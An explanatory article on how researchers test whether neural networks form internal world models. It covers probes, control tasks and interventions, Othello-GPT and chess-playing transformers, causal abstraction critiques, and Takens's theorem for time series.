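# Which domains make it easy to test whether a model has learned an internal world model

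## What a claim about an internal world model says

In research on artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation, inside a system, of the environment that its data came from. Training seldom requires a neural network to form one directly, so whether a given network has one is an open question. A language model, for example, is trained only to predict the next item (a token) in a sequence. Some researchers claim that such networks also build an internal record of the process behind the sequences, such as the board behind a list of chess moves or the street plan behind a list of turns. Others think the networks rely on many unconnected rules of thumb. How easily this question can be settled depends on the domain, because a board game supplies facts to check a network against and ordinary prose mostly doesn't.

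*‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine, September 2025) traces the idea of an internal world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943 he suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. Early AI programmers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used one to answer questions about blocks on a table top, but these models couldn't cope with messier settings. Deep learning revived the idea because a network might form a model by itself.

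*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. From here on, unless marked otherwise, the term means an internal representation from which a simple map can recover the state of the process that generated the data. This is the sense relevant to the dispute over rules of thumb. A toy example can explain most of what "state" and "simple map" mean here.

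### A line with five positions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of network on a simple world. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of positions numbered 1 to 5. Three tokens describe its moves: R takes it one position up, L takes it one down, and "stay" leaves it where it is. L is illegal at position 1, and R is illegal at position 5. A program generated training sequences of a hundred moves, choosing each move at random from the legal ones. The training data contained only the move tokens, not the walker's positions.

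The state of a process is the set of facts about it at one moment that determine what can happen next. Here, the state is only the walker's position. The histories "R, R, L" and "R, stay" both leave the walker at 2, so the same sequences of moves can follow. The transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the move. R adds one to the position, L subtracts one, and "stay" leaves it unchanged. A process like this, with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them one token at a time, is a finite automaton.

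A perfect predictor of these sequences would give "stay" and R a probability of one half each at position 1, L and "stay" one half each at position 5, and all three tokens one third each anywhere between, so it needs to tell the ends of the line from the middle. A merely good predictor need not keep track of the position. A network could do fairly well using a few dozen rules, such as that another R is unlikely after a long run of R's, with nothing inside it that corresponds to being at position 4. The claim that the network has a world model of the line means that something inside it corresponds to the current position.

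### Reading the state out, and changing it

As a network processes a sequence, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small second model that an experimenter trains to predict a chosen fact from these activations. It is often linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of them. For the line, the experimenter would run the network on several thousand histories, save the activations at the end of each, label them with the true position, and train the probe on most of these labeled examples. The experimenter would then use the remaining examples to test whether the probe also works on histories it wasn't trained on.

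A high score on those leftover pairs means little without a baseline to compare it with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. The probe itself may also have learned the task.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to measure that in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the list of numbers that the language model ELMo produces for that word. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because these tags aren't based on any fact about English, a probe can get them right only by memorising the tag for each word.

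A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with the hidden layer did nearly as well on the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Simple probes memorise too, as the linear probe's 71.2% on random tags shows. As Belinkov notes, control tasks of this kind suit properties of single words, and it is less clear how to build them for anything larger. A position on the line depends on a whole history, so an untrained network is the easier comparison there.

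Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may never use it. To test whether it does, experimenters use an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations and observe the output. On the line, one could run the network on a history that ends at position 3, alter the activations until the probe reads 5, and let the network finish its computation. If the output depends on that representation, the probability of R should fall to almost nothing. The counterfactual answer is the output that would be correct if the edited state were the real one, and here it is easy to work out.

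Changing 3 to 2 leaves all three tokens legal, so the next-token probabilities should stay the same. An experimenter who tried only that edit would learn nothing from seeing no change.

Results from language show why the extra step is useful. Belinkov describes one experiment in which using a probe to edit a network's activations improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the network was using what the probe found. In another, experimenters removed properties such as parts of speech and found that high probe accuracy for a property did not necessarily mean that removing it caused a large drop in the network's performance.

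### The definition in symbols

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this experimental practice into a definition. They split the network at some layer into an earlier part, f₁, and a later part, f₂, and examine the activations Z that pass between them.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the five-position line |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the walk itself |
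| α: W → X | observation | writing the walk down as tokens |
| X | the network's input | the token sequence |
| f₁: X → Z | the earlier layers | the same |
| Z | activations at the cut | the same |
| f₂: Z → Y | the later layers | the same |
| Y | the network's output | probabilities of L, "stay" and R |
| M | the candidate world model | a position from 1 to 5 |
| φ₁: W → M | what M records about the world | where the walker is now |
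| g: Z → M | the map that reads M from Z | a linear probe |

The activations contain the world model M if φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. The left side maps the world directly to M, which here gives the walker's position. The right side must give the same result by encoding the walk as tokens (α), running the network on them up to the cut (f₁) and applying g to the activations. Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so Li and colleagues allow it to hold approximately. They read an imperfect fit as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour, with cruder heuristics possibly explaining the rest.

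The definition is empty unless g is restricted. If g can be any function, one can choose any g and define φ₁ as the result of the long route, and the equation will hold by construction. Fixing M in advance helps only a little. Suppose f₁ passes the moves of a chess game along unchanged. A g complex enough to replay the game would return the correct board every time, but g would be computing the board itself, so the result would show only that the network had kept the moves. Li and colleagues therefore require g to come from a class of simple functions, usually linear ones, that the experimenter names beforehand. They restrict φ₁ in a similar way, so that M records something a person could recognise as a fact about the world.

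Interventions don't make this restriction unnecessary, because an edit can change the output as predicted even when the model doesn't implement the proposed algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a test that transplants part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks that the output changes as the algorithm would predict. A map decides which part of the activations corresponds to which variable of the algorithm. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complex. They also found that, with a flexible enough map, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on the task of working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object, even though those models can't do the task at all.

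In the same experiments, a simpler map was enough for a perfect score as training went on, which suggests that much of the evidence comes from the map's simplicity. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several findings that some concepts are stored in other ways. So when a linear probe fails, the state may be absent, or it may be stored in a form the probe can't read.

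### Conditions that rule out trivial cases

A map can satisfy the equation trivially, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude such cases. A world model is *learned* if no map as simple as g could compute M directly from the input X, and *emergent* if no such map could compute M from the output Y. It is *causal* if M determines some varying aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if M determines the whole output, so that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂. It is *local* if it works only for a subset of the world's states. Li and colleagues expect to find at most local world models in a general-purpose system.

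In the five-position line, a representation of the position would be emergent but not learned. It would be emergent because a perfect predictor gives the same output at 2, 3 and 4, so nobody could recover the position from the output. It would not be learned because the position is always 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's. This is a linear function of the input, so a linear probe could find it directly from the input, without the network.

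Li and colleagues illustrate the causal conditions with a network that other researchers had trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held the unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The unit is causal for the tone of the output but far from causally complete, because tone doesn't determine which character comes next.

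Ordinary data can also mislead about causality. Suppose a network predicts the line perfectly and a probe recovers the position perfectly from one group of its activations, but the later layers use a different group. On every normal input, the output will still match what the probed position implies, because both follow the true position. The two groups will encode different positions only if someone edits one of them. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the equation on activations that no real input would produce, which an intervention can create.

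Their definition covers states and leaves transition rules for later work. *Beyond World Models* (2025) counts something as a world model only if it also tracks the rules by which states change. The difference matters because a probe could find the correct position after every move whether the network updates the old position or recounts all the R's and L's from the beginning each time.

### Two other uses of the term

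Researchers who care mainly about what a network does can define its world model by its outputs alone. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, assume that the world is a finite automaton. A network has recovered that automaton if, after every valid history, the continuations it can generate are exactly the valid ones. Networks tend to give every token a nonzero probability, so in practice a continuation counts only if each of its tokens exceeds a probability threshold. They prove that this condition is equivalent to the network getting the set of valid next tokens exactly right after every valid history.

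The words "exactly" and "every" make this definition strict. A common shortcut is to check only whether the network's most probable next token is legal. On the five-position line, a program that always answers "stay" would pass that check every time, because "stay" is legal everywhere, even though the program contains no information about the walker. It fails the full definition because it never generates an R.

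The other use comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by pursuing rewards. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a game-playing agent from two parts. A large network learned from recorded play to represent and predict the game, and a small controller then learned to act using that network. They also trained a controller entirely inside the large network's predictions and then transferred it to the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) takes the same approach with a much newer architecture. A network of this type, trained explicitly to predict an environment's next internal state, is called a latent world model.

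Designers build a latent world model into a system deliberately, so researchers don't have to search for it. They can still ask how accurate it is and whether it contains a world model in the sense of Li and colleagues, since a module built to predict a game doesn't necessarily represent the game's state in readable form. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* raises a similar concern about video generators, which can produce strikingly realistic footage but still be unreliable as simulators if they lose track of what is out of sight.

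### Noughts and crosses from a lookup table

A system can satisfy the behavioural definition of a world model without satisfying the internal one. Li and colleagues give the example of a noughts and crosses program that consists of a table listing the legal next moves for every possible history of play. The table is long but feasible, since the game has fewer than a million possible histories. By the behavioural definition, the program has completely recovered the game. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game, and most people would probably agree. Nothing in the table corresponds to a board, and two histories that lead to the same position sit in unrelated rows.

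Whether the internal definition gives that verdict depends on what counts as the program's activations. If they are just a row number, no simple formula turns the number into a board. But if each row has its own unit that switches on when the program consults it, a linear probe can read the board without error by memorising the answers, because it has a separate set of weights for each row and can store the board there. A control in the spirit of Hewitt and Liang would reveal the memorisation, since the probe could fit randomly assigned boards just as well. Testing the probe on rows left out of its training would also reveal it. A linear probe is therefore not necessarily simple when it has very many activations to draw on.

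Conversely, a network might represent the position correctly in an earlier layer but produce illegal moves because its later layers don't use that representation.

The strength of the lookup-table objection to behavioural evidence depends on the size of the world. On the five-position line there are always at least two legal moves, so the number of hundred-move sequences exceeds 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to store in a table. A network that handled all of them correctly would have to be using some compact procedure, but we couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it represents the position anywhere in readable form.

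### Why the domain matters so much

All of these tests compare the network with information from outside it. A probe requires the true state as a label for every example. An intervention requires the counterfactual answer, so that a successful edit can be distinguished from damage. The behavioural definition requires a complete account of which continuations are valid, and the scores that Vafa and colleagues based on it in 2024 can be used only by someone who can query the true automaton. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues say that evaluating world models requires studying domains that have a state structure and a known true state, and a domain chosen for that reason is called a test bed.

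The domains that have produced evidence so far follow this pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts findings about language models by whether they concern behaviour, representations or mechanisms. For world models, it lists work on navigation, planning and games under behaviour, and the decoding of board states, space and time under representations. Under mechanisms, where interventions belong, the only world-model work it cites edits the representation of a game board.

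On a page of a novel, the facts that determine what can happen next might include where everyone is standing, what each of them believes, and who owes money to whom. No one has the full list. An experimenter can still pick one fact and train a probe for it, but as Belinkov observes, the method only finds properties that someone defined beforehand. A poor choice of property can lead the experimenter to miss a representation that is there. Even with the walker on the line, if a network stored the position as a single number, a linear probe trained to tell odd positions from even ones would fail, and an experimenter who tried only that probe might conclude that the network did not represent the walker's position.

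Interventions are even harder to evaluate. Suppose an edit makes an angry character calm. Some continuations become more likely and others less, but no rule determines which next word is now correct, so the experimenter has to rely on human judgement of whether the new text seems calmer. On the line, there is an exact correct answer for every state and every edit.

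## Board games, where the true state and the answer after an edit are known

The five-position line gives an exact answer for every edit, but it is too simple to prove much, since anyone can find the walker by counting tokens. Board games also give exact answers, and counting tokens isn't enough to work out the board. A short program can replay any list of moves and print the resulting board, so the experimenter has a true label for every square after every move. Another program can list the legal moves on any board, including boards that no game could produce, so the experimenter also has a correct answer for every edit.

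Most of the work uses Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their colour on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose it is Black's turn, C4 is empty, D4 holds a white disc and E4 a black one. Black may play C4, because that traps D4. If E4 is changed to white and F4 is empty, playing C4 no longer traps any discs in that row, so it is illegal unless it traps some along another line. The rules determine which moves are legal after the edit, even if the edited board could never arise in play.

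Othello is a good test because moves flip discs already on the board. The list of moves shows which squares are empty, since a square stays empty until someone plays on it. The colour of a disc is much harder to follow because it can change many times, depending on the whole course of the game, and no weighted sum of the moves gives it.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots), on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of moves, and each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. The data did not include the board, the discs or their colours, or show which squares are next to each other.

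On games it hadn't seen in training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained on only about 140,000 human championship games, had an illegal top prediction 5.17% of the time.

Memorisation can't explain the first result. Othello allows four opening moves, and the researchers generated a training set with no games that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. A copy of the model trained on this set still had an error rate of 0.02% on games whose move sequences it had never seen.

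To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty from the activations of each layer. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7% at the seventh layer. They still mislabelled about 25% of squares on the random network, so their flexibility alone can't explain the low error. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form.

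They then edited the representation to see whether the network used it. Take a position where E6 is white, and suppose we want one where E6 is black and everything else is the same. Gradient descent, which normally adjusts a network's weights, can adjust its activations instead:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations at the latest move, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and α is the step size. Repeated steps shift the activations until the probe reads E6 as black. An edit at a single layer is unlikely to last, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still encode the original board, and this undoes part of the change. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

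The legal moves on the edited board are the counterfactual answer. If there are N of them, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's N highest-ranked moves plus the number of legal moves missing from those N. These two numbers are always equal, so each wrong move adds two to the score. Over 1,000 test cases with positions that legal play can reach, the average score was 0.12, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The unedited predictions scored 2.68 against the same answers.

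Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have encountered them in training. The average there was even lower, at 0.06 against 2.59. However, the score uses the known number of legal moves and depends only on how the network ranks moves, so a network could put a fair amount of probability on illegal moves and still score perfectly.

The same edit can also show which squares matter for a prediction. Li and colleagues applied it to each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which is consistent with the players trying to win.

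### Mine and yours

The non-linear form resulted partly from the choice of labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same trained network, but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was enough.

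| Method | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| No probe: the most common label for that square at that move | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter so much, suppose the network stores +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent. Then +1 means black on Black's turn and white on White's. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply the stored number by another that represents whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't multiply two of its inputs. A linear probe trained on both players' turns can therefore identify the empty squares but has to guess the colours. About half the squares are empty over a typical game, so the probe should get about 75% right, counting all the empty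 squares and half of the rest by luck. The probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication.

Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by addition. A linear probe has one direction in activation space for each label of each square. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction for E6 at each layer changes E6 from "yours" to "mine". Scored in the same way as before, these edits gave an average of 0.10 errors, against 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.723 with no edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave an average of 0.02 errors, against 0.11 for the gradient method.

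Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "black" and "white" labels and "mine" and "yours" labels, and a program that implements the rules perfectly can supply either. So the first team knew the rules exactly but still didn't know which variables the network would use. Nobody had derived "mine" and "yours" from the rules beforehand, though the choice looks obvious afterwards, because a move's legality depends on which discs are the player's own, and the same conditions then serve for both players. The usual description of the game, with black and white discs, suggested the other labels. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

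They add an example from physics. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or, equally, a linear representation of squared distance, which is the natural quantity because Newton's law uses it.

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, although this isn't part of the board state. A linear probe could identify these discs with an F1 score of about 97 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct.) Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486, so this information also affects the network's predictions. A player who can see the current board doesn't need it, and an experimenter who worked only from the definition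 of the state would have had no reason to look for it.

Othello probes can score well without tracking flips, because empty squares are easy to label and a disc often still has the colour it had when first played. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a stricter baseline that includes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence that the network follows the flips, and by this standard the case for a world model is strongest with the mine/yours labels. Raw accuracy remains high in later work. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that linear probes score between 99.4% and 99.5% at each of the last three layers, on 1,000 games not used to train them.

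*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes how to change several squares at once by adding their vectors together. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers that have to represent more than one version of the game. Because two representations can look alike without the network using them in the same way, it tests them by editing the board with a probe trained for one version while the network plays another. Adding the vector at all eight layers gives the strongest steering but, according to the paper, may push the activations further than necessary.

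*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the question to several other language models. Vafa and colleagues have tested Othello networks using only their outputs and how they generalise after further training.

### Chess, and a variable without a rulebook

Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on the network trained on championship games. That left open whether networks form a usable internal board only when trained on artificial data, such as random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset had been too small. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks read each game one character at a time, in ordinary chess notation, and learned to predict the next character.

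The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. In a random sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

A chess square can be empty or hold any of six kinds of piece in either colour, which gives 13 possibilities. Karvonen followed the mine/yours finding and trained separate linear probes for White's moves and for Black's. The best probe labelled 99.6% of squares correctly, against about 75% on a network with random weights. The arrangement of pieces isn't quite the whole state in chess, though. For example, whether a player may castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved, which the probes didn't cover.

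For the intervention, he found a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the "my pawn on C2" direction from the activations, leaving the moves in the input unchanged. He then sampled five moves from the network and checked them against both the original board and one without the pawn.

| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece deleted |
|---|---|---|
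| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is less conclusive than it looks. The unedited network fails mostly because it moves the deleted pawn, and an edit that merely discouraged moves from C2 would fix that without creating an empty square. The left-hand column is better evidence. After the edit, 14.6% of the larger network's moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the edited one. So at least 6.6% of its moves were illegal before the deletion and legal after it. One such move is a queen going to C2, which its own pawn occupies on the original board. Without the edit, only 0.1% of the network's moves were illegal on the original board.

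Karvonen also found that deleting the C2 pawn had the side effect of making the probes' readings of the other pawns less distinct. His results aren't directly comparable with the Othello ones, because he checked whether sampled moves were legal, while the Othello score compares the full list of legal moves.

Human games also reflect the players' skill, which random games don't. A linear probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same probe on a network with random weights. Karvonen then built a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. Adding this vector to the larger network's activations raised its win rate against Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. In games from the normal starting position, adding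 the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%.

Those are big effects, but we can't check them as we can check the deleted pawn, even though both experiments use the same network and nearly the same method. No program computes what the correct prediction would be if the same players were 500 points stronger. A higher win rate fits the idea that the network estimates skill and uses the estimate, but it would also fit a vector that just makes the play more careful.

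*A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) looks for chess representations in off-the-shelf language models, without further chess training. Probes found them in a Qwen model and, much less accurately, in a Mistral model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess networks on sequences chosen to expose mistakes rather than on ordinary games. Its linear probes label pieces by absolute colour, as the first Othello probes did, so a low score could reflect the choice of labels.

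*Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses 10 million games to compare how well different architectures track the board. It trains the networks on the board state, which makes the comparison clean, but the results can't show whether the networks would have learned to represent the board without that training.

### Causal abstraction

These interventions are informal cases of causal abstraction, the idea behind the transplant test that Sutter and colleagues studied. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory, in which an algorithm explains a network if swapping the network's activations has the same effect as swapping the algorithm's variables.

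An algorithm can work out the board from the moves, then the legal moves from the board. To test whether a network does the same, we take two games, one in which D4 is mine and one in which it is yours. We run the algorithm on the first game, but give D4 its value from the second, and record the legal moves. We then run the network on the first game, replacing the activations that stand for D4 with those from the second. The swap works if the network's answer matches the algorithm's. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps that work.

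The experimenter still has to decide which activations represent D4, and there may not be a single neuron that does. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the whole list of activations and treats a few of the rotated coordinates as the variable. It adjusts the rotation to maximize the number of swaps that give the right output.

Sutter and colleagues object to this method with a theorem that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network. The theorem needs a few assumptions, and two matter most. Each layer must keep enough information to distinguish every input from every other, and for every output there must be some activations that produce it. Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated map can then make every swap succeed by recovering the entire input, computing the algorithm itself, and setting the activations to values that produce the required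 output.

One of their experiments shows how this misleads. They trained a small network to report whether the vectors matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the result of each comparison was easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third, which seems to show where the network does the computation. With flexible maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

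The usual reply is to restrict the maps, as the 2025 definition by Li and colleagues does. Sutter and colleagues agree that their problem doesn't arise when the maps are linear, but they have no principled reason to choose linear maps over others, so they recommend deciding case by case. Their results give some practical support for restricting the maps. A flexible map failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training, so a test on new material can catch some of these false successes. Linear maps followed the network's real ability more closely than flexible ones, though they sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself.

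*Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that even a linear map can combine features with no causal connection so that they imitate the variable the experimenter was looking for. More flexible maps raise that risk, but they may be needed where the variable isn't stored linearly. That need seems modest so far. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do use clearly non-linear codes.

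The Othello results are less exposed to the objection than a typical swapping experiment, mainly because of how the researchers found the directions. Distributed alignment search fits its map to the same outputs the map is meant to explain. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to label squares, with no information about how the network would respond to an edit. They could still choose the layers and the strength of the push, but those choices leave little room to fit the legal moves on 1,000 different boards. The first team's probes also learned only from board labels, so their non-linear edit has the same protection. I trust these results more because of how the probes were trained than because the maps are linear.

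### A bag of heuristics

The edits show that the later layers use a representation of the board, but not how the network computes that representation or turns it into a list of moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report that jylin04 and co-workers posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, examines both questions. Their best guess is that the network uses many independent local rules rather than a compact algorithm, though they can't rule out that it also has one.

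One rule traced through the first two layers roughly says that if someone has played A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is blank, then B4, C4 and D4 shift towards "theirs". This is often right, but it is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine". The network then takes longer to settle on the correct label, and later layers correct the mistake. Across many games, the probes' readings of a square rose and fell from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up fallible rules.

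For the second step, from board to moves, the team counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. Each pattern is a line of enemy discs with the player's own disc at the far end. A corner, for example, has 18 patterns, because three lines start there and each can trap one to six discs. The team found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. In three of the later layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns.

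The causal evidence for these neurons is weaker than the detection scores. When the team switched off a pattern neuron in the middle layers, the probability of the matching move fell by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, the probability rose by 15%, so the neurons there seem to lower the probabilities of legal moves, perhaps to even them out.

This is consistent with the intervention results, because a collection of rough rules can produce a board that later layers use, and overwriting that board would then change the moves, as the experiments found. The team planned to rebuild the network by hand from its rules and expected success to add evidence for an internal board. By the definition used here, the network has a world model however messy its method of computing the state.

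The heuristics limit what we can conclude from the unreachable boards. No legal game can produce these boards, but most of the individual lines on them may also occur in legal games. A neuron that detects "C4 empty, D4 yours, E4 mine" will work on reachable and unreachable boards alike. The low error on unreachable boards therefore shows that the network combines its readings of separate squares correctly, but not that it applies one general rule for trapping discs across all positions.

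The word "heuristic" also covers two different things. The rule about A4 is a shortcut that sometimes gives the wrong answer. The patterns in the second step are the rules of Othello written out square by square, and a complete list of them would always give the right answer. A commenter on the post pointed out that even a compact program for checking legal moves looks like many local checks when a parallel machine runs it.

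Another commenter argued that a transformer's architecture largely determines how it does the first step. The obvious method, updating the board after each move, takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. By the layer where the network finishes computing the board for an earlier move, it is too late to use that board to compute the current one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a result consistent with this account. Linear board representations appear even in single-layer transformers, which are too shallow to replay a game move by move, and they get stronger with depth. The edits are therefore evidence that the model represents the board state, but they don't show whether it has learned the rule for how each move changes that state.

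The network does not have to work out the whole board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues checked whether a fully correct board or a fully correct list of legal moves appeared in an earlier layer. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often toward the end, perhaps because simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, with an average error of 0.112 compared with 1.988, so the network seems to use both the board and some other method.

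If the network relies on fallible rules, its rare mistakes should cluster in unusual situations, and the LessWrong team suggested looking there. *How High Is 0.6?* includes one such case. A player with no legal move must pass, which breaks the usual alternation of turns, but the transcript doesn't mark the pass. The network's top move was illegal about 0.06% of the time over all positions, but 1.33% of the time straight after a pass. A network that tells "mine" from "yours" partly by counting odd and even moves would make mistakes after a pass, although the error rate alone can't show that this is the cause.

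## When the state is already in the input or the output

A weighted sum of the moves can identify the empty squares on an Othello board, but not the colours of the discs. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish empty squares from filled ones. It was right 98.9% of the time after Othello-GPT's first attention step, which copies information about earlier moves to the latest one. That score shows little more than that the network kept its input.

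The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues uses two conditions, "learned" and "emergent", to deal with cases where the state is already in the input or the output. Here g is the probe, f₁ is the layers before it, and f₂ is the layers after it. A world model is learned if no simple map h from the input satisfies h = g ∘ f₁, and emergent if no simple map h from the output satisfies h ∘ f₂ = g.

Both conditions apply to one variable at a time, so a domain can meet them for one variable but not another. Whether it meets them also depends on which maps count as simple, since a map complex enough to replay the game could recover the colours from the input too.

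### Takens's theorem

The first condition is particularly hard to meet with physical time series. If a system's state takes n numbers to describe and an instrument records only one number at each step, a single reading leaves out most of the state. But Floris Takens proved in 1981 that a window of 2n+1 consecutive readings is generally enough to recover the full state, because each state produces a different window and a smooth map leads from the windows back to the states. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, so five readings of the angle are enough, and fewer often work.

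The number 2n+1 comes from the dimensions needed to keep different states from sharing the same readings. Suppose n is 1 and the states form a loop. If we plot each reading against the next, the loop becomes a curve on a flat page. The curve may cross itself, and at a crossing two different states have the same pair of readings. If we plot three successive readings instead, the curve is in three-dimensional space, where a small change to it separates any strands that touch. The word "generally" is needed because some instruments fail however many readings we take. One that records how far the pendulum is from vertical, but not on which side, can't distinguish a swing from its mirror image.

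Suppose a network learns to predict the next reading, and an experimenter finds a smooth copy of the whole system in its activations. Li and colleagues point out that any long enough window of the input probably already contains the same copy, so finding it in the activations may not be evidence of much learning.

The network may not need training. In an echo state network, the internal connections stay random. *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks* (2019) conjectured that, under certain technical conditions, such a network almost surely forms a copy of the system when it receives one reading per step. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) reviews a weaker, proven result that the probability of forming a copy is greater than zero if the network has more than 2n+1 units and some further conditions hold.

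Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, tested ordinary sequence models on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They trained the models to predict the next value of one variable from a noisy record of it, then used probes to try to recover the other two from the models' activations. Before any training, the probes worked better on a state-space model, which is designed to retain as much of the past input as possible, than on a transformer. Training improved recovery from both, and the transformers slowly caught up. Only this improvement is evidence of learning, and it seems to matter for the task, since models from which a non-linear probe could more easily recover the two unseen variables also tended to predict better (a correlation of 0.76).

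Takens's theorem guarantees a smooth map from windows of readings to states, but that map may be highly nonlinear, so a linear probe on the raw window can still fail. If a linear probe then succeeds on the activations, the network's layers have done part of the reconstruction. The theorem is therefore the strongest objection to claims that rest on flexible probes or on the overall shape of the activations. It also ignores noise. Ostrow and colleagues show that a window with too few readings amplifies noise and one with too many distorts the reconstruction, so a network can learn something useful by combining past readings well. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) treats the reconstruction as something the network computes, and examines when a transformer's attention performs it.

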